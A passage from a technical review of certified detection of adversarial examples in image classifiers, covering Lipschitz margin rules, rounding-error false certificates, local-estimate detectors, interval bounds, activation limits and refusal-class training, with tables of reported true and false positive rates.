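so an adversarial example with a radius above ε must be more than ε away from its original. Adversarial examples within the budget can have certificates too, but only for radii of at most ε − radius(x), and the detector refuses them. In the worked example, an attacker who ignores the budget and makes a change of size 2 to the input of margin 0.3 could reach a margin of 2.53, far above the threshold.

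### Which benign inputs the rule refuses

Because the rule is a test of the certified radius, its FPR needs no separate theory:

FPR at budget ε = share of benign inputs whose certified radius is at most ε.

Published robustness results therefore put an upper bound on the FPR of a detector that nobody has built yet. Brau and colleagues define certified robust accuracy as the fraction of test samples that a model classifies correctly and for which ε is a certificate. The detector accepts all of these samples, as well as any that the model certifies under a wrong class, so its FPR is at most 100% minus the certified robust accuracy.

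*Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) reports certified accuracies for SortNet, a network with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 in the l∞ norm. On MNIST, at an l∞ budget of 0.3, certified accuracy was 93.40%, so the detector would reject at most 6.6% of clean images. On CIFAR-10, it was 56.94% at 2/255 and 40.39% at 8/255, which allows FPRs of up to 43% and 60%. On a 64 × 64 pixel version of ImageNet, it was 9.54%, which allows an FPR of up to 90%. These results were the best of their kind, or close to it, when the paper appeared.

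Some of the refused inputs lie within ε of a class boundary, and others are refused only because the bound is loose. Brau and colleagues describe signed distance classifiers, networks whose score for a two-class problem is the distance to the boundary, with a sign that indicates the side. On such a network, the rule would refuse only inputs within ε of the boundary.

The margin rule can refuse more inputs than the recall-side definition requires. If any two benign inputs with different predicted classes are more than ε apart, no benign input is an adversarial version of another, and a detector that could identify the benign inputs could satisfy the definition with an FPR of zero. The margin rule cannot use this separation because its proof relies only on margin(x) being nonnegative, which is true of random noise as well as photographs. The rule therefore also refuses attacks that start from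 inputs no user would ever send. Knowledge of the benign inputs could lower the FPR, but someone would have to express it in a form that a proof can use.

### Results on SortNet

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues tested the rule on a SortNet classifier for CIFAR-10. They compared it with two detectors that refuse inputs whose certified radius is below ε, one on SortNet and one on CRM, a network that its designers trained for large margins and a small Lipschitz constant. All three detectors had a TPR of 100% at every budget, so only the FPRs differ:

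| l2 budget | Margin rule, SortNet | Radius rule, SortNet | Radius rule, CRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10.5% | 22.0% | 25.2% |
| 0.3 | 31.5% | 59.0% | 68.0% |
| 0.5 | 58.5% | 86.0% | 96.0% |
| 1.0 | 95.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

At a budget of 1.0, the margin rule refuses every adversarial example and 95% of clean images, so a refusal is almost no evidence of an attack. Using half the threshold, with the weaker guarantee, would lower the false positive rate at that budget to 58.5%, the same as the full rule's rate at a budget of 0.5.

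At a budget of 0.5, the fully certified detector had an FPR of 58.5%, not the 35–41% stated in the paper's discussion section. That range comes from two other detectors in the same experiment, which replace L with a local estimate. Their FPRs were 35.3% and 40.7%, but their guarantee covered only 65.3% and 50.0% of the successful adversarial examples.

The gap between the two SortNet columns is harder to explain. With the same network, L and norm constant, the margin rule and the radius rule are equivalent and must refuse the same images. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues present the lower FPR as an advantage of their reduction. Their appendix restates the radius formula, with a constant of √2 for l2 and 2 for l∞, but does not explain the gap.

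One possible reason is that the two columns use different constants. If the margin rule used √2 and the radius rule used 2, their thresholds would be √2 · ε and 2ε. The results allow a rough check, since a higher threshold can never refuse fewer images from the same set:

| Threshold on the margin | Source, under this assumption | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.141 | Margin rule, ε = 0.1 | 10.5% |
| 0.200 | Radius rule, ε = 0.1 | 22.0% |
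| 0.424 | Margin rule, ε = 0.3 | 31.5% |
| 0.600 | Radius rule, ε = 0.3 | 59.0% |
| 0.707 | Margin rule, ε = 0.5 | 58.5% |
| 1.000 | Radius rule, ε = 0.5 | 86.0% |
| 1.414 | Margin rule, ε = 1.0 | 95.0% |
| 2.000 | Radius rule, ε = 1.0 | 100.0% |

The FPR rises with the threshold except for one drop, from 59.0% to 58.5%. Two slightly different samples of test images could plausibly produce a drop that small, but nothing in the paper confirms that this is the cause.

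If the margin rule's lower FPR is right, it may rely on a threshold that the proof does not support. A neuron in SortNet adds a bias to each of its inputs, applies an activation function, sorts the results and takes a weighted sum in which the absolute weights add up to at most 1. Its output therefore cannot change by more than the largest change in any of its inputs, which gives Zhang, Jiang and colleagues a Lipschitz constant of 1 in the l∞ norm. This constant also limits l2 attacks, because the l∞ size of a change never exceeds its l2 size, but it allows each score to move by the full ε. The safe threshold for an l2 budget of ε is therefore 2ε. A threshold of √2 · ε requires a constant of 1 in the l2 norm, which the architecture does not guarantee.

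A small network shows the difference. Its input is again a single number t, and its scores are t for class B and −t for class A. SortNet's rules permit this network, and each score changes by exactly as much as t does. A benign input at −0.05 is classified as A with a margin of 0.1. An attacker with a budget of 0.5 can move it to 0.45, where it is classified as B with a margin of 0.9. A detector with a threshold of √2 · 0.5 (about 0.707) accepts the altered input, while one with a threshold of 2 · 0.5 (1.0) rejects it.

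The measured TPR of 100% does not show whether the CIFAR-10 detector has this flaw. To rely on the result, a reader needs to know the norm in which L = 1 holds and the constant in the threshold. If the threshold was √2 · ε and L = 1 is proved only for l∞, the results in the fully certified column are empirical, and a proven guarantee on this network requires accepting the radius rule's higher FPRs.

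### Rounding errors

The rounding errors that broke the certified radii in Jin and colleagues' experiments also threaten the margin rule, both in the network's scores and in the detector's arithmetic. To find their counterexamples, they moved each input by the full radius in the direction that reaches the boundary soonest, then tried neighbouring floating-point numbers until one changed the class. Ordinary attacks miss these inputs, which may lie inside the radius by a difference that appears only in the thirteenth decimal place. In some cases, their attack still worked after they subtracted 0.1 from the radius.

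Rounding can also make a Lipschitz certificate false, even though L is usually an overestimate and leaves room for small errors. Murray tested a certifier by Tobler and colleagues that has a machine-checked proof and computes with exact fractions, so the only rounding is in the network. The tests used three classifiers in 32-bit arithmetic, for MNIST, Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. Searching near the class boundaries, Murray found false certificates for all three, meaning pairs of inputs within the certified distance that the network classified differently. The distances were between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, which is too small to matter in practice. At the budgets that people use for these models (0.3, 0.25 and 0.141 in the l2 norm), a search among ordinary 8-bit images found no false certificates.

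Murray got a different result when he let the attacker choose the weights. In the MNIST model, he added a bias of one million to every neuron of the last hidden layer and gave the output layer a second bias that, in exact arithmetic, cancels the first almost completely. The biases don't affect L either, so the certifier still issued certificates for 9,549 of the 10,000 test images. In 32-bit arithmetic, however, the large values leave rounding errors about a million times larger than before. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, but 24 of the certificates were false at the standard budget. Similar changes to the other two models produced 204 false certificates for Fashion MNIST (2.5% of those issued) and 370 for CIFAR-10 (7.9%). The search could have missed some, so the true numbers may be higher.

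Each of these pairs is a counterexample to the proven guarantee, because the detector accepts an input that has a neighbour of another class inside the budget. The accepted image in every pair is the unaltered one, and Murray did not require the altered image to pass the threshold as well. The experiment therefore does not show that an attacker could get 370 altered CIFAR-10 images accepted, or measure how often an attacker could exploit the failure. The danger is greatest for a buyer who receives a finished model from someone else, because neither its accuracy nor its certificates would reveal the added biases.

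Raising L does not repair the proof. Two inputs can be arbitrarily close and still round to different outputs, so the network as the computer runs it has no Lipschitz constant at all. Murray instead keeps the constant of the exact network and adds a separate limit on how far rounding can move the scores anywhere within ε of the input. In a detector this raises the threshold:

refuse z if margin(z) ≤ √2 · L · ε + (allowance for rounding).

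The allowance is calculated from the weights and the number format, unlike a fixed safety margin, so the million-sized biases would make it far larger and the detector would refuse the affected inputs. Murray's certifier rejected every certificate that his searches had refuted. It takes milliseconds per input, and its extra refusals reduced certified accuracy only slightly except on CIFAR-10, where measuring the model before deployment recovered most of the loss. The method covers dense networks with simple activations such as ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, but not smooth ones such as the sigmoid. Murray checked the theory by machine, but the program he ran is ordinary Python code that has not itself been proved correct.

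Computing L can go wrong in a similar way. For an ordinary layer in the l2 norm, the constant is the largest factor by which the weight matrix can stretch a vector, and software can only approximate it. Power iteration, a common method, approaches the value from below, so stopping it early makes both L and the threshold too small. Murray uses Gram iteration, which approaches the value from above, and tracks the rounding error so that the result is never below the true constant.

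## Certifying detection on networks without a usable Lipschitz bound

SortNet's architecture fixes its Lipschitz constant L, so the margin rule can use that value. For an ordinary downloaded ResNet or vision transformer, an operator has to compute an upper bound on L from the weights. In networks of that size, the bound is so loose that the rule refuses every input. Zhang and colleagues therefore replace L with an estimate made near each input, but part of the proof then no longer holds.

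### Why the global bound is too loose

*Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) calls the product of the layer constants arguably the most popular bound for large networks. The product is exact only if the direction that each layer stretches most becomes, after the activation function, the direction that the next layer stretches most. If the true stretch is half the maximum at each of 50 layers, the product is too large by a factor of 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵.

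Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, measured the gap between lower and upper bounds on L for ResNet-50, a 50-layer ImageNet classifier. For the lower bound, they computed how steeply the output changes at 200,000 images and took the largest value. The upper bound, the product of the layers' Lipschitz bounds, was about 40 orders of magnitude higher, and it was around 10²⁷ even before training. They argue that the lower bound is much closer to the true value for realistic inputs. On the smaller ResNet-18, they searched for steeper slopes by mixing the 1,000 images with the steepest ones, and the slopes rose by less than a factor of two. A margin rule that used the product for ResNet-50 would have a threshold about 10⁴⁰ times higher than one based on the measured slopes.

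Computing the layer constants more accurately does not close this gap. *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration* (2023) computes the layer constants with several methods and compares each resulting product with a reference product of precisely computed constants. For ResNet-152, the product was 1.9 times the reference with Gram iteration, about 84,000 times with a method that relies on power iteration, and about 3 × 10⁹⁶ times with a third method. Errors multiply across layers, so an overestimate of 5% per layer grows to a factor of about 1,700 over 152 layers. Gram iteration avoids most of this error, but the product is still far too large even when every layer constant is exact.

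Khromov and Singh give no upper bound for vision transformers, because the attention layers multiply parts of the input by each other and so have no global Lipschitz constant. Designers can modify a transformer to have one, but keeping it small greatly reduces accuracy. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (2025), a language model with 145 million parameters and a constant below 10 reached 21% accuracy on internet text. Matching the 39.4% accuracy of an ordinary model required an upper bound of 10²⁶⁴.

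Measured slopes are far smaller than these bounds, but they cannot replace L in a proof, because the network may be steeper between the sampled points. In a two-dimensional example, Khromov and Singh found a largest slope of 135.8 at the training points and 144.2 among a million points spread over the whole domain. The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants was 389.1. The steepest places lay near the class boundary, which is where adversarial examples end up.

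### Perturbing the input once

The simpler of the two substitutes, D_Adv in the paper and the perturbation detector here, attacks each input that it receives. Let b be the class that the classifier gives the received input z. For any input u, let m(u) be the score of b at u minus the highest score of any other class. At z this is the ordinary margin, and m(u) is negative wherever the classifier prefers another class. The procedure has three steps:

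1. Starting from z, take up to ten gradient steps that work against class b, never going further than ε from z, and stop as soon as the class changes. Call the end point z′.
2. Estimate a local constant, L′ = (m(z) − m(z′)) / (√2 · max(‖z − z′‖, ε)).
3. Refuse z if m(z) + m(z′) ≤ √2 · L′ · ε.

The test copies the inequality behind the margin rule, with z′ in place of the unaltered input x and L′ in place of L.

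Since z′ is never more than ε from z, the maximum in step 2 is always ε, so √2 · L′ · ε equals m(z) − m(z′). The test in step 3 then no longer depends on L′ and becomes m(z) + m(z′) ≤ m(z) − m(z′), which is true exactly when m(z′) ≤ 0. The detector therefore refuses an input if a ten-step attack on it changes its class, and accepts it otherwise. It is closely related to A²D, which also tries to change the class of each input.

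The simplified rule also explains why the detector catches so many attacks. If z is a successful adversarial example within the budget, the original x lies within ε of z and has a different class, so there is always a class change to find. The FPR is the share of benign inputs on which the ten-step attack succeeds.

### Adding a local centroid

The centroid detector, D_lc in the paper, runs the same search and then a second one in the opposite direction. From z, it takes ten gradient steps that increase m and stops at a point w, which Zhang and colleagues call the local centroid, although w approximates the nearby point of highest margin, not a centre. They prove that a continuous climb never leaves class b, but ten steps of finite size could in principle leave it.

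Suppose z is an adversarial version of x. Then w and x have different classes, and the margin inequality applied to this pair gives

margin(w) + margin(x) ≤ √2 · L · ‖w − x‖.

The distance from w to x is at most d + ε, where d = ‖w − z‖. An adversarial input must therefore lie at least (margin(w) + margin(x)) / (√2 · L) − ε from its centroid. The detector again replaces the unknown quantities:

L′ = (m(w) − m(z′)) / (√2 · max(‖w − z′‖, ε)),

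refuse z if d ≥ (m(w) + m(z′)) / (√2 · L′) − ε.

A class change is enough for refusal here too. If m(z′) ≤ 0, then m(w) + m(z′) is at most m(w) − m(z′), so the fraction is at most max(‖w − z′‖, ε). By the triangle inequality, ‖w − z′‖ is at most d + ε, so the fraction is too. Subtracting ε leaves at most d, so the detector refuses z. With the same z′, the centroid detector refuses everything that the perturbation detector refuses, and possibly more.

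### The condition L′ ≥ L*

Zhang and colleagues prove that each detector refuses an adversarial example x̂ if its estimate L′ is at least L*, the smallest constant for which the margin inequality holds on the relevant pair of inputs. For the perturbation detector, the pair is the original and the altered input:

L* = (margin(x̂) + margin(x)) / (√2 · ‖x̂ − x‖).

For the centroid detector, the centroid w of x̂ replaces x̂ in this formula. The proof also requires that the search changed the class, meaning m(z′) ≤ 0.

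For the perturbation detector, L′ ≥ L* implies a class change. This condition gives m(z) − m(z′) ≥ margin(x̂) + margin(x). Since z = x̂ here, this reduces to −m(z′) ≥ margin(x). The search must therefore end at a point whose margin in another class is at least as large as the original input's margin in its own.

For example, if the budget is 0.5, the attack uses all of it, the original has a margin of 0.4 and the altered input has a margin of 0.3, then L* is 0.7 / (√2 · 0.5), or about 0.99. The table shows three possible results of the search.

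| m(z′) | L′ | m(z) + m(z′) | √2 · L′ · ε | Decision | L′ ≥ L*? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.40 | 0.99 | −0.10 | 0.70 | Refuse | Yes |
| −0.10 | 0.57 | 0.20 | 0.40 | Refuse | No |
| 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.25 | Accept | No |

In both of the top two rows, the detector refuses the input because the search changed the input's class. The proof covers only the top row, where the search happened to go deep enough. The comparison with L* is redundant for the centroid detector, because the proof already assumes a class change, and that alone forces the refusal.

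### Three levels of protection

Zhang and colleagues distinguish three levels. Detection is fully certified when a valid L is available for all inputs, as on SortNet; the detector then provably refuses every successful attack within the budget. Detection is conditionally certified for the adversarial test examples that meet the L* condition. The cert% is the share of all successful in-budget examples that meet it. The third level, empirical protection, covers examples that the detector refused in the test although they did not meet the condition. Their share is the TPR minus the cert%.

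The table gives results for three ordinary pretrained networks: VGG16 on CIFAR-10, and ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 on ImageNet. Each cell lists TPR, FPR and cert%, in that order, as percentages.

| Network | l2 budget | Perturbation detector | Centroid detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 0.05 | 100 / 15.3 / 63.2 | 100 / 15.6 / 62.4 |
| VGG16 | 0.1 | 100 / 29.5 / 76.4 | 100 / 29.9 / 75.0 |
| VGG16 | 0.3 | 100 / 74.8 / 83.4 | 100 / 75.8 / 80.4 |
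| VGG16 | 0.5 | 100 / 92.7 / 82.6 | 100 / 93.6 / 78.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.1 | 99.5 / 9.0 / 20.4 | 99.7 / 9.4 / 63.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.5 | 99.6 / 34.4 / 38.1 | 99.3 / 32.8 / 80.4 |
| ResNet-50 | 1.0 | 99.8 / 54.8 / 41.9 | 99.8 / 53.5 / 76.3 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.1 | 97.4 / 2.8 / 35.1 | 100 / 3.6 / 63.0 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.5 | 97.0 / 14.0 / 39.8 | 99.0 / 15.4 / 72.3 |
| ViT-B/16 | 1.0 | 98.0 / 25.0 / 58.8 | 99.3 / 26.6 / 77.5 |

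The centroid detector refused every successful attack on VGG16 at a budget of 0.1. The condition held for 75% of these attacks, and protection against the other 25% is only empirical. None of the detections is fully certified. The detector also refused about 30% of clean images.

The attacks were generated with the basic iterative method, which the detectors also use for their own search, so the TPRs are for a fairly favourable case. On ViT-B/16, the centroid detector's advantage over A²D shrinks as the budget grows. A²D refused 11.2% of clean images at every budget. At budgets of 0.5 and 1.0, that is fewer than the centroid detector refused, but A²D also caught fewer attacks (90.3% and 93.1%).

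Cert% depends heavily on the detector. On ResNet-50, it is two to three times higher for the centroid detector than for the perturbation detector, while on SortNet it is higher for the perturbation detector (58–72%, against 37–58%). Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the size of clean margins. An ordinary network gives confident clean images very large margins. To meet the condition, the perturbation detector's search would have to go equally deep into another class, but it stops at the first class change. In the centroid detector, the large margin of w enters both L′ and L*, which tends to bring them closer together.

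Many examples narrowly meet or miss the condition. On VGG16 at a budget of 0.1, the median of L′/L* was 1.03 for the perturbation detector and 1.01 for the centroid detector. A slightly better or worse search could therefore change cert% a lot.

Some of the paper's numbers are inconsistent. The centroid detector has a lower FPR than the perturbation detector on ResNet-50 at 0.5 and 1.0, which would be impossible if both had used the same z′ on the same images. The appendix text also reports a TPR of 69–96% for the perturbation detector on CIFAR-10, but the detailed CIFAR-10 table shows at least 98.8% for every attack. The text may be left over from an earlier version.

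### Searching harder for L′

To raise cert%, Zhang and colleagues make several local estimates and use the largest as L′. A larger L′ meets the condition more often but also makes both detectors reject more inputs.

| Data set, l2 budget | Detector | cert% before | cert% after | Rise in FPR (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0.05 | Perturbation | 63.2 | 98.0 | 0.4 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.1 | Perturbation | 76.4 | 93.5 | 2.0 |
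| CIFAR-10, 0.1 | Centroid | 75.0 | 89.5 | 2.0 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.5 | Centroid | 78.8 | 100.0 | 5.0 |
| ImageNet, 0.1 | Perturbation | 20.2 | 86.5 | 1.0 |
| ImageNet, 0.1 | Centroid | 64.0 | 82.0 | 1.9 |
| ImageNet, 0.5 | Centroid | 80.8 | 89.6 | 5.8 |

The cert% of 100 at a budget of 0.5 comes from a detector that refuses about 98.6% of clean CIFAR-10 images, so that result has little practical value. The gains at small budgets come with far fewer refusals. The TPR barely changed, so the extra search mostly reclassified already refused attacks from observed to conditionally certified.

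How much the stronger estimate slows detection is less clear. One table in the paper lists 71 milliseconds per image for the perturbation detector on CIFAR-10, rising to 183 with the stronger estimate. Another lists a ninefold increase for the same change, from 22 to 201 milliseconds. Both used the same type of graphics card, unless the second departed from the stated default. On ImageNet, even the basic perturbation detector took 190 milliseconds, although Zhang and colleagues say that perception in a self-driving car has to finish within tens of milliseconds.

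### What an operator can learn from cert%

An operator can compute L′ but cannot tell which refusals are certified, because L* depends on the unaltered input. A cert% of 75 in testing also doesn't mean that a refusal in deployment has a 75% chance of being certified, because the attacker may use a different method from the tester's. For example, an attack that aimed for a large wrong-class margin cut the centroid detector's cert% on CIFAR-10 from 75.0 to 8.5 at a budget of 0.1, although the detector still refused every attempt.

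Zhang and colleagues also prove a limit on the error from using z′ and L′ in place of the real quantities, and describe it as fully computable. But the formula requires a global upper bound on the Lipschitz constant, which an ordinary network lacks. They check the limit on SortNet, where the constant is known.

A more fundamental problem is that the certificate covers refusals, while the recall-side guarantee that no successful attack gets through requires a proof about each input the detector accepts. Both detectors can accept an input because a ten-step search found no class change, which does not prove that none exists. On ViT-B/16 at a budget of 0.1, the perturbation detector accepted 2.6% of the successful attacks. In each of those cases, the original photograph lay within ε and had a different class, but the search missed it. The paper's statement that its detectors provably refuse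 any in-budget change of class is therefore true only with a valid L.

### What a run-time certificate would need

To certify an acceptance, the system has to prove from z alone that no input within ε of z has a different class. A local version of the margin rule can do this:

accept z only if margin(z) > √2 · L_z · ε,

where L_z is a proven upper limit on how fast the output can change between z and any point within ε of it. If z were a successful in-budget attack, the original would be one of those points, and the margin inequality would make the condition false. *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks* (2021) proves the equivalent statement for certified radii. L′ cannot serve as L_z, because it comes from one pair of points and so never exceeds the true constant. Taking the largest of many such estimates brings it closer to the true constant from below, but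 not above it.

Computing the exact local constant is NP-complete, according to *Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* (2025), but an upper bound is enough. At each layer, the 2021 method finds the neurons that stay at zero for every input in the ball, leaves them out, bounds how much the rest of the layer can amplify a change, and passes the enlarged ball to the next layer. The bound is well below the global one for small ε. On a 2017 graphics card, computing it took one second for a small CIFAR-10 network, 16 seconds for AlexNet and 52 minutes for a single input to an ImageNet version of VGG-16.

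Newer methods also benefit from restricting the inputs to a small region. *ExLipBaB* (2026) computes exact constants by dividing the input space into regions where the network is linear. For one small network, the constant over the whole space was 4.23 and took six minutes to compute. When the inputs could vary only between −0.1 and 0.1, the constant was 3.32 and took five seconds, and using it would lower the threshold by about a fifth. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) is designed to compute a strict upper bound over a ball around a chosen input while remaining practical for larger networks. Verifiers, programs that try to prove properties of a network directly, are another option. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) compare their speed and scalability on standard hardware in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. An operator willing to add components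 to the model could instead use *Certifying Adapters* (2024), which makes randomized smoothing work with networks pretrained on clean data, though the certificate would then apply to the smoothed model.

Improving these bounds cannot make the FPR arbitrarily low. If the perturbation detector's search changes the class of a benign input, no one can prove that the class is constant around that input, so a sound version of the local rule has to refuse it too. On the standard VGG16, the FPR is therefore at least 29.5% at a budget of 0.1 and at least 92.7% at 0.5.

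The same reasoning accounts for the high FPRs in a small l∞ experiment, where the centroid detector refused 80% and 90.5% of clean CIFAR-10 images at budgets of 1.5/255 and 2/255. These budgets allow large changes. Changing all 3,072 values of an image by those amounts makes an l2 change of 0.33 or 0.43, and the detector already refused about 76% and 87% of clean images at l2 budgets of 0.3 and 0.4. Zhang and colleagues instead attribute the high FPRs to a looser L′ in the l∞ norm.

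### Retraining the classifier

To go below that minimum, the builder has to change the classifier so that fewer benign images lie near a boundary. Zhang and colleagues tried two standard ways of doing this on VGG16. Adversarial training uses attacked images as training data, here with l2 attacks of size 0.5. Gaussian augmentation adds random noise to the training images instead. The centroid detector then had these FPRs:

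| l2 budget | Standard training | Gaussian augmentation | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 15.6% | 7.2% | 4.0% |
| 0.1 | 29.9% | 13.8% | 7.6% |
| 0.3 | 75.8% | 35.4% | 20.0% |
| 0.5 | 93.6% | 51.5% | 32.2% |

The centroid detector's TPR stayed at 99% or higher throughout. On the adversarially trained network, the perturbation detector caught only 92.0% of attacks at a budget of 0.05 and 94.9% at 0.1. Its search evidently finds a class change less often on a network trained to resist such searches, even when the original image is within the search's range.

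Retraining removes the main advantage of these detectors, which is that they work on an unmodified model. Adversarial training also often lowers accuracy on clean images, and the FPR does not reflect this loss because a benign image that the detector accepts and the classifier mislabels is not a false positive. The results for the retrained networks include neither clean accuracy nor cert%, so it is unclear how much accuracy, if any, was lost in lowering the FPR, or whether the L* condition holds more often.

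## Certified detection by training, masking and exhaustive checking

Zhang and colleagues lowered the FPR by retraining VGG16, but they gained no proof about the inputs their detectors accept. A builder who can retrain may prefer to train the network so that a proof is easy to compute. Some attacks alter only one part of an input, for example by putting a sticker on a road sign or adding words to the end of a prompt. To defend against these, the builder can keep an ordinary network and run it on every version of the input with one part removed.

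### Interval bounds

Interval bound propagation works out how far each number inside a network can move when an attacker changes the input. With an l∞ budget of ε, each pixel value starts with an interval of half-width ε. Suppose the inputs to a layer lie in intervals with midpoints c and half-widths r. A layer with weights W and biases b then produces values in intervals with

midpoints Wc + b and half-widths |W|r,

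where |W| is W without its minus signs. A ReLU replaces any negative end of an interval with zero. After the last layer, the method has a lower and an upper limit on every class score, valid for all altered images within the budget. If the lower limit for the correct class exceeds the upper limit for every other class, no attack within the budget succeeds.

The calculation takes about as much computing as two runs of the network, as Baharlouei, Sheikholeslami and colleagues note in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes* (2022). However, it treats the neurons of a layer as if they varied independently, which can make the bounds loose. Suppose two neurons compute max(t, 0) and max(−t, 0), and t can lie anywhere between −1 and 1. At most one of them is positive, so their sum never exceeds 1, but the intervals allow a sum of 2. These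 errors build up from layer to layer, so developers include the bounds in the training objective, which favours weights that keep them tight. A slower method, β-CROWN, splits the problem into cases wherever the sign of a neuron is undetermined. With N such neurons there can be 2^N cases, so the method suits a final check better than training.

*Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope* (2017) trains networks with another bound of this type, a convex shape that encloses every set of scores an attacker can produce. If every point in that shape gives the same class, the input cannot be adversarial. Accepting only such inputs gives a detector a sound run-time test, which local estimates of L could not provide. The detector's FPR is the share of benign inputs for which the proof fails.

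### Limits on activations

Shumailov, Mullins and colleagues (2019), in *The Taboo Trap*, trained networks whose neurons stay within set limits on ordinary images. They first ran the training images through a network, recorded the largest activation in each layer, and set the layer's limit at a chosen percentile of those values. They then trained the network with a penalty for every activation above its limit. In use, the detector refuses an input if any activation exceeds the limit for its layer. The only extra work at run time is comparing numbers. (Their printed formula refuses an input when the count of violations is zero or more, which would refuse everything, but the text makes the intended rule clear.)

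The original Taboo Trap has no certificate. With the FPR below 1%, it refused these shares of successful attacks:

| Attack | LeNet-5, MNIST | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| One gradient step, size 0.02 | 7% | 1% |
| One gradient step, size 0.04 | 27% | 16% |
| One gradient step, size 0.08 | 73% | 91% |
| One gradient step, size 0.1 | 88% | 92% |
| PGD, size 0.07 | 63% | 94% |
| DeepFool, 5 steps | 14% | 5% |

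This rule is worst at detecting small changes, which hardly move the activations. DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that alters the answer, nearly always evaded detection. Shumailov and colleagues accept this because they designed the trap to stop attacks that need little computation on low-power devices. They suggest keeping the limits secret and varying them between products, like a cryptographic key. A certificate cannot rely on that secrecy because it must hold against an attacker who knows the limits.

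Activation limits can support a proof when combined with interval bounds, and the type of guarantee depends on those bounds. Suppose the limit for a neuron is 2. If its activation is provably between 0 and 1.5 for every image within ε of x, and every other neuron also provably stays within its limit, then no alteration within the budget can trigger a refusal, even if an attacker chooses it for that purpose. This is a specificity-side certificate.

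As an example of a recall-side certificate, suppose the bounds allow the neuron to range from 0 to 5, and the correct class leads its rival by 3 minus the activation. The lead could fall to −2, so the ordinary proof fails. But the detector rejects any image with an activation above 2. For the images it accepts, the builder can narrow the interval to 0–2, which keeps the lead at 1 or more. Every altered image within the budget is therefore either rejected or correctly classified.

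*Towards Certifiable Adversarial Sample Detection* (2020) introduced a certified version, the Certifiable Taboo Trap (CTT). Its abstract claims guaranteed detection of adversarial inputs "for certain l∞ sizes", under an assumption it calls reasonable. This is a claim about recall, but Zhang and colleagues, as noted earlier, place CTT on the specificity side and add that some adversarial inputs get through. The abstract is compatible with misses at other sizes, but it does not claim that every flagged input is certain to be adversarial, and guaranteed detection does not imply this.

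Anyone relying on CTT should check whether "certain sizes" means every change up to a given size or only changes of particular sizes. Only the first matches the budget of a recall-side certificate. The results for the original Taboo Trap suggest that a trap that catches large changes may miss small ones.

### An extra class for refusals

Sheikholeslami, Lotfi and Kolter (2021), in *Provably Robust Classification of Adversarial Examples with Detection*, trained the detector and the classifier as one network. They added an output, a, that means "refuse". The network refuses an input when a has the highest score. An image x with correct class y passes verification if, for every other class k,

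min over x̂ within ε of x of max(F_y(x̂) − F_k(x̂), F_a(x̂) − F_k(x̂)) ≥ 0.

The correct class or the refusal class must score at least as high as k on every altered version. An ordinary robustness certificate requires this of the correct class alone.

A network with a single input number t shows what the extra class adds. Its scores are 1 − 3t for class A, t for class B, and 0.6 for refusal.

| t | Class A | Class B | Refuse | Output |
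|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.6 | A |
| 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.6 | A |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 | Refuse |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | Refuse |
| 0.7 | −1.1 | 0.7 | 0.6 | B |

Suppose a benign input of class A lies at t = 0 and the budget is 0.5. Class B overtakes class A at 0.25, so an ordinary certificate fails. But B overtakes the refusal class only at 0.6, outside the budget, so the input passes verification. A benign input of class B at 0.7 also passes. No classifier without refusals could be robust at both points, because an input at 0.35 is within 0.5 of each and would have to be given both labels. The drawback is that the network refuses every benign input between about 0.13 and 0.6.

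The training objective has three parts. The first penalises errors on clean images. The second penalises errors under the worst attack within the budget and counts a refusal as wrong. The third does the same but counts a refusal as correct. Changing their weights trades accuracy on clean images against verified robustness. Nobody can compute the worst attack exactly, so the objective uses interval bounds instead.

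On CIFAR-10, at an l∞ budget of 8/255, Sheikholeslami and colleagues report a provable error below 63.63% and an error of 55.6% on clean images. At 16/255, the figures are 67.92% and 66.37%. If refusals of clean images count as errors, the clean error is an upper bound on the FPR. The exact FPR cannot be calculated from these figures because they do not separate refusals from wrong labels.

The verification condition allows the network to refuse x itself, so a network that refused everything would pass. A builder therefore needs both error rates. Sheikholeslami and colleagues found that adding the refusal class improved on interval bounds alone, especially at large perturbation budgets. But SortNet later certified 40.39% of CIFAR-10 images at 8/255 without refusing any, even though, by Tramèr's reduction, detection at 8/255 is only about as hard as classification at 4/255.

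Baharlouei and colleagues extend the method to several refusal classes, since one class may be too simple to cover all the adversarial examples near a set of images. One refusal class and an extra layer could in principle achieve the same, but the extra layer loosens the interval bounds. On a toy problem with 400 points, the bounds verified 14 points through one of two refusal classes and failed on 13. On an equivalent network with one refusal class and one more layer, they verified 8 and failed on 21. Adding classes alone did not help in training, because nearly all adversarial examples ended up in a few of them. Adding a penalty that spreads the examples across the classes raised verified accuracy over a single refusal class by more than 5% on CIFAR-10 and more than 2% on MNIST.

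### Bounding the detection score

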